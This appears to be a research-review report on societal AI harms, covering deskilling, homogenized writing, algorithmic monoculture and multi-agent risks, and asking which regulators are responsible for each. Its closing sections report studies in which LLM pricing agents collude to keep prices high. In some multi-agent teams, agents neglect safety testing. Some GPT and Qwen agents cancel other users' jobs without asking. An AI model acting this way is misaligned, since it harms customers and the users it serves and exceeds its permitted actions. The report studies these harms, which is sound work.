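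In 2026, AI began to solve important open problems in mathematics. In October, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, three graduate students at MIT, published a survey of 268 early-career mathematicians from nearly 60 institutions. *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (Romero, 2026) reports that about 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months, while 9% said it had risen. Some of this is worry about careers, since 76% expected tenured jobs to become harder to get, but 77% also felt less motivated to do research. Many evidently want to find proofs themselves, since 86 of them would be very unhappy if AI solved a problem they were working on and only six would be very happy, even though mathematics would have its answer sooner.

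Many also feel they can't opt out. Over half of those who use AI in their research dislike doing so, yet more than 60% pay for subscriptions themselves, according to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研：AI让七成研究生萌生退意* (2026). About 17% of all respondents spend $200 a month on the top version of ChatGPT, mostly because they fear falling behind in the race to publish.

We can't tell from these answers how many people will leave. The questionnaire began in one department and spread, so people with strong feelings were probably more likely to fill it in. Someone whose chance of staying fell from 90% to 85% counts the same as someone who has decided to quit. But everyone answered before November, when Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for 167 years, and morale may well be lower now.

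*Mathematics of the Future* (Etingof and Gerovitch, 2026) argues that AI will change mathematicians' work without making them obsolete. Etingof and Gerovitch want the profession to care less about who proved a theorem first and more about understanding, judgement and explanation. Departments would hire people based partly on talks and discussions, instead of treating papers as decisive. Mathematical effort could keep much of its worth in such a profession. But people who entered the field to prove theorems would need a different goal, and the proposal doesn't settle how many of them universities would pay.

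Effects on income are easier to trace in music. The streaming service Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all new tracks on peak days (Wendel, 2026, *AI music toggle lets users filter content*). Yet these tracks account for only 1–3% of streams, and up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025. At that rate, genuine listening to AI music would make up only 0.15–0.45% of all streams, so Deezer's audiences have hardly abandoned human musicians so far.

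Fake streams can still divert money from musicians because streaming services pool royalties and share them out according to use, as the law firm Venable (2026) explains. Suppose a pool of €1 million covers 100 million real streams, so each earns one cent. If bots add 2 million streams, each stream earns about 0.98 cents, and the fraudsters collect about €19,600. Deezer doesn't pay for the fake streams it detects, so artists on Deezer should lose less than that.

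AI tracks' low share of real listening may not last. Deezer keeps them out of its recommendations, which must reduce their audience, and 97% of the 9,000 people in a survey it commissioned couldn't tell AI songs from a human one. Listeners might not mind if a service recommended such tracks freely. Wendel cites a study for CISAC, the international body for authors' societies, which estimates that nearly a quarter of creators' revenue, or as much as €4 billion, is at risk by 2028. This is a projection, and both organisations have a financial interest in it, since CISAC's members collect royalties and Deezer sells its detection software.

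Copyright bodies are responsible for only some of these harms. A musician can sue over a copied recording or melody, but generally not over a new song in a similar style, and not over large numbers of new songs that make everyone's harder to find. Prosecutors can pursue people who run streaming bots, but they have no case against someone who openly uploads a thousand AI songs. Universities and research funders decide how many mathematicians to employ, but nobody holds them responsible for whether the work still seems worth doing.

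Economists would notice if musicians' earnings fell or mathematicians left their jobs, but not if a mathematician stayed in the same post and stopped caring about the work, because employment records would not change. Researchers and regulators therefore take responsibility for copying and fraud, but none are responsible for the loss of worth itself.

It is debatable whether a regulator should be responsible when AI makes skills less valuable. Nobody appointed one when calculators made mental arithmetic less valuable. The argument for treating AI differently is that it could devalue many skills at once, leaving people with fewer alternatives. The evidence from mathematics and music is too narrow to establish that.

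### Who controls the systems

When employers replace workers with AI, part of the money they save goes to the companies that supply the AI. Uuk and colleagues' "power" category covers the concentration of military and political power, as well as economic power, in those who possess or control AI.

Such concentration can start with the cost of computing. Bengio and colleagues report that developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres. Very few companies can match that, and most others rent models from those that can. As a customer rebuilds its work around a rented model and lets go of the staff who could do that work without it, leaving becomes expensive, so the supplier can raise prices or dictate terms. Its profits then pay for more computing and lobbying.

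Another path goes through labour. Workers who can halt production by striking have some hold over employers and governments, and they lose it if AI can replace them. (Some researchers fear that humanity as a whole could lose its influence this way, which they call gradual disempowerment.)

The evidence of harm would be stronger if a few companies kept their lead for years and their customers couldn't leave when prices rose. A large market share alone would not be enough. To show that economic power had become political, researchers would need cases in which governments made concessions to a company because they could no longer do without its systems.

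The supply of computing power is already highly concentrated. Nvidia designs most of the chips that developers use to train advanced models, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of those chips, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google provide most of the world's rented cloud computing. These three cloud companies have also invested billions of dollars in leading AI developers (Microsoft in OpenAI, Amazon and Google in Anthropic). The market for models is more open. Several American and Chinese companies compete closely, and some publish models that anyone can download and run, so a customer who dislikes one supplier can often move to another.

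AI use is uneven too. Bengio and colleagues estimate that over half the population uses AI in some countries, but probably fewer than 10% do across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. In Denmark, larger firms are more likely to adopt it, according to Bonin and colleagues. These gaps could give rich countries and large firms a further advantage, although low use is only indirect evidence of low power.

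There are also small signs of dependence on AI companies. A graduate student who dislikes a tool but pays $200 a month for it because their rivals have it is in a weak bargaining position. Economists depend on these companies for data. Brynjolfsson and colleagues and Edlich and Slok all rely on figures Anthropic publishes about how people use Claude. If Anthropic stopped publishing them, researchers would lose one of their few measures of what AI does at work, and no outsider could easily replace it.

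Competition authorities are responsible for the market side of this harm. They have investigators, economists and legal powers, and courts can overrule them. But in the United States, they can't act against a monopoly, or its high prices, unless they show that the company excluded rivals by improper means. Merger rules also apply only when one company gains enough control over another. In March 2025, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided that it could not review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a merger, because Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but had not gained control of it.

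Political influence is mostly outside the mandate of competition authorities, which typically ask whether customers pay too much or get worse products. An AI company could treat its customers very well while ministries became unable to function without it. Officials who keep lobbying registers can publish who met a minister, but they usually can't limit how much a government depends on one supplier.

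Research has a similar gap. Competition economists can measure market shares and prices, but no research community has an agreed way to measure the political power that a company gains from its AI. Political power gained through AI therefore lacks the dedicated researchers and regulators that market power has. The worst outcomes on the experts' severity scale, such as authoritarian lock-in, are political.

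## Harms to shared knowledge and human skill

AI can harm a society by burying reliable information under unreliable text, making people's writing and ideas more alike, weakening skills that people stop practising, and taking over decisions that people would rather make themselves. These harms can occur even if nobody loses a job and no company becomes more powerful. One person who uses AI in these ways usually loses little and may gain a lot, so the harm depends on how many others do the same. Most of the evidence concerns individuals or small groups over a few minutes or months, so a lasting loss to society is an inference from it.

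### When reliable sources get harder to find

Suppose the web has 100 pages about a medical question, and 80 of them are reliable. A reader who opens pages at random needs 1.25 attempts on average to find a reliable one. AI tools then add 300 unreliable pages, none of which makes a noticeable difference on its own. The 80 reliable pages still exist, but they are now only a fifth of the total, so the reader needs about five attempts.

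AI can also reduce the supply of good material. A programmer who asks a chatbot instead of posting on Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site, gets an answer sooner, but other programmers can't read or correct it. Activity on Stack Overflow has fallen steeply since ChatGPT appeared.

Whether people end up worse informed is much less clear. Bengio and colleagues warn that AI-generated text can contain subtle errors, and that chatbots often tell users what they seem to want to hear. They also note that AI can make complex subjects like medicine easier to understand. Someone who used to rely on bad health websites may learn more from a chatbot, even if the websites keep getting worse.

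The amount of AI text is a poor measure of the harm because people may never see most of it. Similarly, the many AI tracks on the music service Deezer attract few listeners. To show lasting harm, researchers would need to track what people read over several years and test whether their beliefs became less accurate. AI companies have much of the data needed for this but share little of it.

The European Union comes closest to making a regulator responsible for this harm. Under its Digital Services Act, online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce the risks their services pose to civic discourse and elections. The European Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. These rules cover how a large search engine ranks AI-written pages, but not the many small websites that publish them. The EU's AI Act also gives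 the spread of false content as an example of systemic risk, but only for general-purpose models (quoted in Uuk et al.).

Media regulators in many countries can penalise a broadcaster for an inaccurate news programme, but they usually have little power over an ordinary website. Many people would object to giving them more, since a government body that decides which websites are accurate could easily abuse that role. Misinformation research is well established and covers this harm, at least where it involves false claims. EU regulators cover it in part, but most other places have no regulator that does.

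### Writing and ideas that grow alike

Chatbots tend to give similar suggestions to people who ask similar questions. A writer who accepts a suggestion may produce a better story, but has no way of knowing that many others have accepted much the same idea.

Dong and Yakura (2026) tested this with metaphors in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*. Native and non-native English speakers wrote metaphors either without AI, with AI suggesting both metaphors and explanations, or with AI suggesting only the explanation for their own metaphor. Dong and Yakura then used software to represent the meaning of each metaphor as a list of numbers, and scored each one by how close it was to the average of the others, so higher scores mean a less varied collection.

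AI-suggested metaphors raised the similarity score from 0.421 to 0.457 for native speakers and from 0.398 to 0.451 for non-native speakers. Non-native speakers were the more varied group without AI, but the difference was no longer detectable when AI suggested the metaphors. When people supplied the metaphor themselves, their ideas stayed about as varied as without AI, although the explanations made the full texts more alike.

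Independent judges gave higher creativity ratings to people who had used AI's ideas, so each writer has a reason to use them even though this leaves the group with less variety. To see whether AI could supply the missing variety, Dong and Yakura also asked language models to imitate the participants, based on the participants' real backgrounds. At ordinary settings, every simulated collection was less varied than every human one.

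Other studies report larger differences. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* describes three in which human-written essays added two to eight times as much variety to a collection as essays by GPT-4. But *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) points out that most research of this kind compares text written entirely by AI with text written entirely by people. Such comparisons provide little evidence about people who use AI for help.

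One experiment with such people found no convergence. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had 211 American undergraduates write essays on an unfamiliar subject and allowed some of them to use AI. Detection software flagged much more of this group's text as AI-generated, yet their essays were no more alike than those of the students without AI. Contractor and Reyes suggest that open-ended essays allow many valid answers. That can't be the whole explanation, because there are many valid metaphors too. Perhaps the essays already had a lot in common, since everyone with the same subject received the same introductory reading.

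Both experiments use cosine similarity, which compares the numerical representations of two texts. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) warns that this measure responds to length. AI had little effect on the length of the students' essays, so length probably doesn't explain why the essays didn't converge. Length could have affected the metaphor results, particularly those that included the explanations.

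Outside the laboratory, some convergence began before chatbots. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) describes software trained to guess scientists' native languages from their English papers. Its accuracy score has dropped by 10 to 12 percentage points, but most of the drop came before ChatGPT, around the time machine translation improved in 2016. The later drop was not statistically significant. Convergence is also not always harmful, since a scientist whose English no longer reveals where they grew up may be judged more fairly.

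Researchers have measured the similarity of texts. None of these experiments tests the feared harm, which is that a society with less varied ideas will invent less or lose parts of its culture.

Psychologists and computer scientists study convergence regularly and are improving their methods, so it has a research owner. It has no regulatory owner. Media regulators protect variety mainly by limiting how many outlets one company can control. Ten newspapers with ten owners would satisfy them even if every journalist drafted articles with the same model. (Decisions can also become more alike when many organisations share a model, which is a separate problem.)

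### What happened to doctors' skills

Skills usually need practice, so a doctor can get worse at a task when software does it. Colleagues can step in when the software fails, unless every doctor in the hospital has become worse at the task too. Then nobody can step in, teach the skill to beginners, or notice the software's mistakes.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 very experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021, the centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen, and used it for only some examinations. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those in the three months after.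 Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after.

Doctors' detection rate fell by six percentage points, or about a fifth of the original rate, though Bengio and colleagues describe this as a 6% drop in the ability to detect tumours. Detection of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, didn't change.

The doctors may not have lost any skill. They performed 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, counting those with AI, so a heavier workload may explain the decline. The patients also differed, although the decline remained after adjustment for age and sex. Even if AI caused the decline, the doctors may have been just as capable but paid less attention on days without it. Patients examined without AI are affected much the same either way, but inattention should be easier to reverse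 than lost skill.

A Norwegian trial found no decline (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

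| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Inexperienced doctors found more polyps with AI. Their detection rate was still higher after they stopped using it than before they started, but mainly because three doctors who tended to find fewer polyps did few examinations in the last stage. Adjusting for differences between doctors removed almost all of this gain. Experienced doctors showed no clear change at any stage.

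Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish decline may have been temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. But AI never helped the experienced Norwegians, so they may not have relied on it enough to lose skill. There were also only six of them, so the margin of error includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The trial is good evidence that some doctors can use AI without getting worse, but it doesn't refute the Polish study.

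AI may even help beginners learn. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that doctors who had trained with AI performed better colonoscopies, but the study included only six doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. A permanent loss of skill across the medical profession is therefore still a hypothesis.

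Medical societies have begun to take responsibility. In *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy*, Mori, Kopylov and colleagues set out the position of the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy. The society calls for training doctors not to rely exclusively on AI, and for monitoring detection rates before, during and after its introduction. These recommendations rest on expert opinion because Mori and colleagues found no prospective studies to base them on. The monitoring recommendation doesn't ask hospitals to take some measurements with the software off, so a hospital that leaves it on could see excellent detection rates while its doctors' own skills declined.

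The society can advise doctors but can't compel them. WEO's *The Legal and Ethical Framework for AI in Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (2025), from the world endoscopy organisation, concentrates on data protection, legal responsibility and fairness. Licensing boards do have legal powers, but a doctor who is no worse than colleagues is unlikely to attract their attention. In endoscopy, lost skill has a small group of researchers and an adviser, but no regulator clearly responsible for it. (Yuichi Mori worked on the Polish study, the Norwegian trial and the curriculum, which gives some idea of how small the group is.)

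### Learning with AI

Students have more to lose than experienced doctors, because they may never acquire the skill. A student who copies one answer from a chatbot misses a few minutes of practice. If most students do this for years, employers will hire and universities will admit people whose grades overstate their abilities.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) found that even a brief session with AI can make people do worse afterwards. In the first experiment, one group of adults worked on 12 fraction problems with an AI assistant and another group worked without one. Everyone was then given three more problems to solve unaided. People who had used the assistant solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while the others solved 74% and skipped 11%.

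This comparison was slightly unfair because Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and people with AI could pass that test without understanding fractions. A second experiment used an unaided test at the start to select participants. The solve rates were then 71% with AI and 77% without, and the difference in skipped problems was no longer statistically significant. The harm to performance looks real but much smaller than in the first experiment, at about one extra unsolved problem for every five or six people.

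Contractor and Reyes found the opposite. Their students had up to 35 minutes to study a subject such as gene editing and write an essay about it, then took a test without AI. Those allowed to use AI while studying scored 63.5%, and the others 56.3%. A week later, the scores were about 54% and 50%, a difference just short of statistical significance. Some students broke the rules during the first test, which may explain about a fifth of the early gain. But none did during the later test, and the 14 other studies that Contractor and Reyes compared also show a gain on average.

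*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026), the largest of the trials, covered 7,200 students and measured learning over whole university terms. Li, Bray and colleagues helped instructors build AI tools for their own courses, such as tutors that ask questions and simulated business meetings, and randomly chose which classes would use them first. Scores on exams taken without AI rose by 0.26 to 0.32 standard deviations, enough to move an average student to between the 60th and 63rd percentile.

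The trial is strong evidence that AI can build skill, but weaker evidence about ordinary chatbots, because students in the comparison classes could presumably use those at home. It shows what a well-designed tool adds to whatever students already do.

How people use AI seems to explain much of the disagreement. In the second fractions experiment, 61% of people with the assistant said they mainly asked it for answers, and this group later solved 65% of the test problems. Those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who had no AI. Among the students who used AI in Contractor and Reyes's trial, only 9% used it solely to do the work for them. That 9% wrote highly rated essays with AI, but their advantage was gone a week later. These comparisons are only suggestive, since people chose how to use the tool and the 9% is probably fewer than ten students.

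Better evidence comes from experiments that steer people towards one kind of use. Contractor and Reyes found six such experiments. Researchers had, for example, told a tutor to withhold answers or required students to take notes. Four of the six experiments improved later test scores.

Motivation may determine which kind of use prevails. The adults doing fractions were paid the same whether they were right or wrong, while the students' payment depended on their performance. Homework often resembles the fractions experiment, because the student mainly wants to finish it. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that students spent less time on online maths problems after ChatGPT's release. On word problems, which are easy to give to a chatbot, their scores rose without supervision and fell in supervised tests. This is the closest there is to evidence of a population-wide loss, but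 the study compares different years, and other things may have changed between them.

Results for working adults are also mixed. Contractor and Reyes cite one study in which programmers who learned an unfamiliar software library with AI did substantially worse on a later test, and another in which senior patent lawyers improved after using an AI drafting tool but junior ones didn't. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), adults did no worse after losing access to AI, and less educated people kept a modest gain, but the follow-up came immediately after the task. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) concludes that the negative experiments don't by themselves establish lasting skill loss, and a positive result after ten minutes can't rule it out.

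Education ministries are the clearest regulatory owners of this harm. Most of them influence what schools teach and how they test it, they can require exams without AI, and voters can hold them to account for poor results. Education researchers have suitable methods and a fast-growing body of trials. School learning therefore has both a regulatory owner and a research owner, although ministries have little control over how students use chatbots at home, and their responsibility usually ends when people leave education. Some professions have an adviser like the endoscopy society for skills that adults lose at work, but many do not.

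### Decisions people would rather keep

People can also hand decisions to AI while they still have the skill to make them. This does little harm when they want to, but it is a concern when people who would prefer to decide for themselves gradually stop doing so.

Effort is one reason people leave AI errors uncorrected. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions, some of them wrong. People were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if the correction took extra work. In another study, a chatbot that helped people write shifted the opinions in their text, and their own opinions, towards those it suggested, even though they hadn't asked it what to think.

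Pressure from other people is another reason. A manager who lets software rank job applicants can still ignore the ranking. But once every manager in a company uses it, anyone who departs from it may have to explain why, and agreeing becomes the safer choice. The managers could lose their discretion without any of them intending to. The survey of young mathematicians suggests that similar pressure can affect whether people use AI at all, since many respondents use it in their research despite disliking it.

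The experiments measure whether people accept a suggestion during a single task. They don't show that people lose control over their lives, or that a society becomes less able to govern itself. Some researchers fear that people with weaker judgement could no longer supervise AI in critical sectors. Bengio and colleagues call such society-wide effects highly speculative and say researchers lack ways to measure them.

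Current law protects people mainly from decisions that others make about them. European data protection law restricts decisions that software makes alone, such as an automatic refusal of credit, but that restriction doesn't apply when someone asks a chatbot for advice and follows it. The AI Act's rules on human oversight mention the tendency to trust automated output too much, but they cover systems the Act classes as high-risk, including hiring software, and not an ordinary chatbot that someone asks about which job to take. The rules also require that a person be able to overrule the system, but this doesn't guarantee that anyone will.

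Psychologists have studied excessive trust in automation for decades, at first in settings such as aviation. But no research field is yet responsible for the wider loss of agency, because researchers haven't agreed on how to define autonomy for people who use AI, let alone on a standard way to measure it. No regulator is responsible for it either, except where a specific law protects a specific decision.

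## Harms from many AI systems acting alike or together

Developers and auditors usually test one model at a time, measuring how often it makes mistakes or follows harmful instructions, and a model that does well can go on sale. But some harms depend on which models other organisations use, or on how AI systems respond to one another, so no test of a single model can reveal them. If many organisations rely on similar models, a person may face the same mistake at each one. AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) that deal with one another may push up prices or neglect a problem that one agent alone would have fixed. Institutions can also fall behind when AI makes it easy to send them things to read.

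### The same mistake everywhere

Suppose five employers each use software that wrongly rejects 20% of good applicants. If the five programs err independently, the chance that all of them reject the same good applicant is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. If all five employers use the same program, the chance is 20%. Of 100,000 good applicants who apply to all five, about 32 would be rejected everywhere in the first case and 20,000 in the second. An auditor who tested any one employer's software would find a 20% error rate in both cases. The total number of wrongful rejections would also be the same, at 100,000, but the shared program would concentrate them on the same 20,000 people.

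Researchers call this algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with farmers who all plant one crop. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) prove that it can hurt employers too. In their model, two firms hire one person each from the same pool, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a shared algorithm that is more accurate than its own judgement. Under fairly mild conditions, there is always some algorithm of this kind that both firms will choose, even though they would have hired better people in total without it. This happens because the firm hiring second has to take the next name on the same list, with the same mistakes, instead of making an independent ranking. The loss arises only when the algorithm is moderately better than people, since a nearly perfect one would still improve hiring.

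*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4.2 million real job applications that one vendor, pymetrics, screened for 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games, and software judged them partly by how an employer's current staff had played. The vendor reused the results for up to 330 days, so one bad session could affect several applications. Of the people who applied for four positions, the software recommended rejecting 10% from all four. If its decisions had been independent, its average rejection rate of 42% would have produced about 3%. Of those who applied for ten positions, it recommended rejecting 4% from all ten.

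These figures don't show that the rejections were mistakes, because independent recruiters would often turn down the same weak applicants. Bommasani and colleagues compared their results with an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies, and found that rejections there looked independent. But the researchers had made those applications about equally attractive, so recruiters had little reason to reject the same ones. Bommasani and colleagues' simulation is more informative. It ran 939 applicants through 495 of the vendor's models, and each applicant was recommended by at least 52 of them, so nobody was unsuitable for everything.

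Language models from different companies often make the same mistakes, so employers may not avoid monoculture by buying from different suppliers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared wrong answers even more often. Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If the rankings had been independent, 0.3% of applicants would have received no interviews. With the language models, about 20% received none, although some of those people may have been a poor fit for the job.

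*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports even closer agreement. Models that got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of them. (Weak models among the 15 may also have dragged the vote down.)

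It is hard to tell how much of this agreement is really shared error, because even two students who sit an exam independently will both tend to miss the hard questions. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the leaderboard data that Kim and colleagues had used, allowing for each question's difficulty. Much of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. Garg and Raghavan had both helped to establish the original worry.

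But the method estimates a question's difficulty from how many models get it wrong, so it counts a question as hard even when the models all fail because of a shared flaw. When Jo and colleagues applied it to OpenAI's models alone, even those appeared unrelated, which is implausible. A job applicant may not care whether the models share a flaw or fail separately, because someone whose unusual career every model misjudges gets no interviews either way.

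Researchers also disagree about how much harm shared screening does overall. Firms with vacancies still hire somebody, so the number of jobs needn't fall. In another simulation by Kim and colleagues, people who found work got jobs they liked better when every firm used the same model, because the favourites received several offers and could choose. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring market it models. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) sets out an objection that would apply even if overall welfare didn't suffer, which is that people whom every firm shuts out could reasonably reject the system if a cheap alternative would shut out fewer. Averages hide this harm because it falls mainly on a minority who may stay unemployed for a long time.

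In the United States, the obvious agency to regulate shared error in hiring would be the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. Under its usual test, an employer fails if it selects one group at less than four fifths of the highest group's rate. The test applies to one employer and one job at a time. That can reveal discrimination, and Bommasani and colleagues found that 10.6% of positions failed the test for Black applicants even though the vendor's overall figures passed. But someone rejected by ten employers has no claim under this test if each employer selects every group at similar rates. No regulator is therefore responsible for shared error in hiring, although computer scientists and economists study it.

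### Markets that move together

Shared errors could do more damage in financial markets, because every sale affects the price that other traders see. Suppose 100 funds use AI to read the news, and each has a 10% chance of misreading a report and selling. If the mistakes are independent, about ten funds sell and the others can buy cheaply. If all the funds use the same model, there is a 10% chance that all 100 sell at once, and the fall in price may cause other programs to sell too. The average number of sellers is ten in both cases, so the average does not reveal the risk that all the funds will sell together.

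The most relevant measurements are of forecasts. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors, where 1 would mean the errors rose and fell exactly together. These figures probably overstate the problem, because if three sensible forecasters all call an event unlikely and it happens, they are all wrong in the same direction without sharing any flaw.

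Copies of one model are a more obvious concern because they tend to make the same errors. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), the errors of agents on the same model had a correlation of about 0.68, and a market of ten was no more accurate than one agent alone. By the standard formula for effective sample size, ten agents with that correlation are equivalent to 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.68), or about 1.4, independent forecasters.

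In a November 2024 report, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together central banks and financial regulators from the major economies, named market correlations as one of four AI-related vulnerabilities that could increase systemic risk, according to Finadium's *FSB calls for review of existing regs as AI adoption accelerates*. The FSB's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) proposes indicators that supervisors could track. It describes monitoring as at an "early stage" and lists market correlations among the vulnerabilities hardest to observe, partly because data are scarce, according to Insurance Journal's *AI’s Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up* (2025).

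The FSB followed this with a set of sound practices in June 2026, according to elmerdata's blog post *AI Is Now a Financial Stability Problem*. That August, FSB chair Andrew Bailey wrote to G20 finance ministers, and his warning about frontier AI focused on cyber risk (FSB press release, 2026). Nobody seems to have good evidence yet on whether AI is making traders act more alike.

Financial supervisors are better placed than employment regulators because protecting the whole system is already part of their job and they can demand data from banks. But the FSB can only make recommendations, and national supervisors often don't know which models funds rely on. Checking each bank's model separately could make herding worse if every bank then chose the same well-tested model. Researchers and regulators both treat herding as their responsibility, but regulators lack much of the competence needed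 to address it.

### Prices that rise without an agreement

AI systems can also do harm through how they respond to one another. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes miscoordination, where agents with the same goal fail to work together; conflict, where agents with different goals fail to compromise; and collusion, where agents cooperate at other people's expense. Few harm taxonomies or US federal documents mention any of these.

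Pricing is the best-studied case of collusion. A shop that cuts its price wins customers only until its rivals cut theirs, so pricing software that learns rivals will match every cut may stop cutting. Customers then pay more, even though nobody agreed to fix prices. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) reported this behaviour in GPT-4 agents in a simulated market after a simple instruction to maximise long-run profit.

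In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) extended the experiment to four sellers and four providers' cheapest models. The agents could see one another's past prices but could not communicate. Lee measured profit on a scale from 0% (normal competition) to 100% (what the four would earn as a monopoly). When all four sellers used Claude, they reached 79%, compared with 72% for Gemini and 24% for DeepSeek. GPT sellers gained nothing, but only because their prices rose above the monopoly level and drove customers away. Mixing providers did not reduce collusion on average.

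Collusion looks more fragile in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, by Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), who used the open model DeepSeek-R1:

| Sellers in the market | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two similar agents | 22% |
| Two agents, one pursuing only short-term profit | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less data on past prices | 7% |
| Two agents, one using a smaller model | 21% |
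| Three similar agents | 36% |
| Four similar agents | 11% |
| Five similar agents | 3% |

The two studies are more compatible than they look, although they disagree about how much protection a fourth seller gives. Different goals and different information weakened collusion but a different model size did not, which fits Lee's finding that a change of supplier is not enough. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) found that agents that saw rivals' past prices and set a new price every round could keep prices high, while agents that worked from summaries of their own profits and updated less often moved towards competitive prices. An authority that inspected only the model and its instructions would miss these differences in set-up.

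The best evidence from real markets involves older software. Lee cites a study of German petrol stations in which profit margins rose after two local rivals both adopted pricing software, but not when only one did, so testing either station's program alone would have revealed no problem.

Competition authorities are responsible for price-fixing, and the US Justice Department has sued RealPage, whose software helps landlords set rents, over data sharing between competitors. But competition law generally requires an agreement, and using programs that track competitors' public prices doesn't count as one. It would also be hard to penalize the right sellers. In Lee's mixed markets, Gemini tended to lead prices up but earned less than Claude or DeepSeek, so a fine for raising prices first would miss the sellers that profited most. Economists study algorithmic collusion intensively, but regulators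 are responsible only for cases that involve an agreement or shared data.

### Agents that leave problems to each other

Companies increasingly divide large jobs among several agents. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested whether a team behaves as safely as one agent running on the same model. One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. It could not do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and treating the required 27 at $4,000 each while discharging everyone else at $500 costs $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to weigh lives against money. Either one agent did the whole job, or a manager agent divided it among eight programmer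 agents.

With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for single agents' programs. The gap was 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7 and about one point with Sonnet 4.6. But on a second task, a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. Developers therefore can't predict how safe a team will be from how the model behaves alone or even in a different team.

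Srinivasan and colleagues traced much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Team members were less likely to test the finished program, to discover that it missed patients, and to fix the problem once they had found it. Those three differences statistically account for 84% of the gap, though they explain the recommender results less well. Group chats and reviews by other agents did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to appoint one agent as safety lead, with authority to change anyone's work, and have the manager write safety requirements for the whole system. All the models came from Anthropic, so other companies' agents might behave differently.

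Those agents shared a goal, but *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) gave each agent a different user and made the users compete for a scarce resource. Across 77 scenarios, it compared these teams with a single coordinator that acted for all the users. When the users were researchers sharing a computing budget, teams running on Claude Opus 5 achieved 30% of the best possible result, against 64% for the coordinator. Larger teams often failed because most agents did nothing. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Some agents running on GPT and Qwen models cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without asking.

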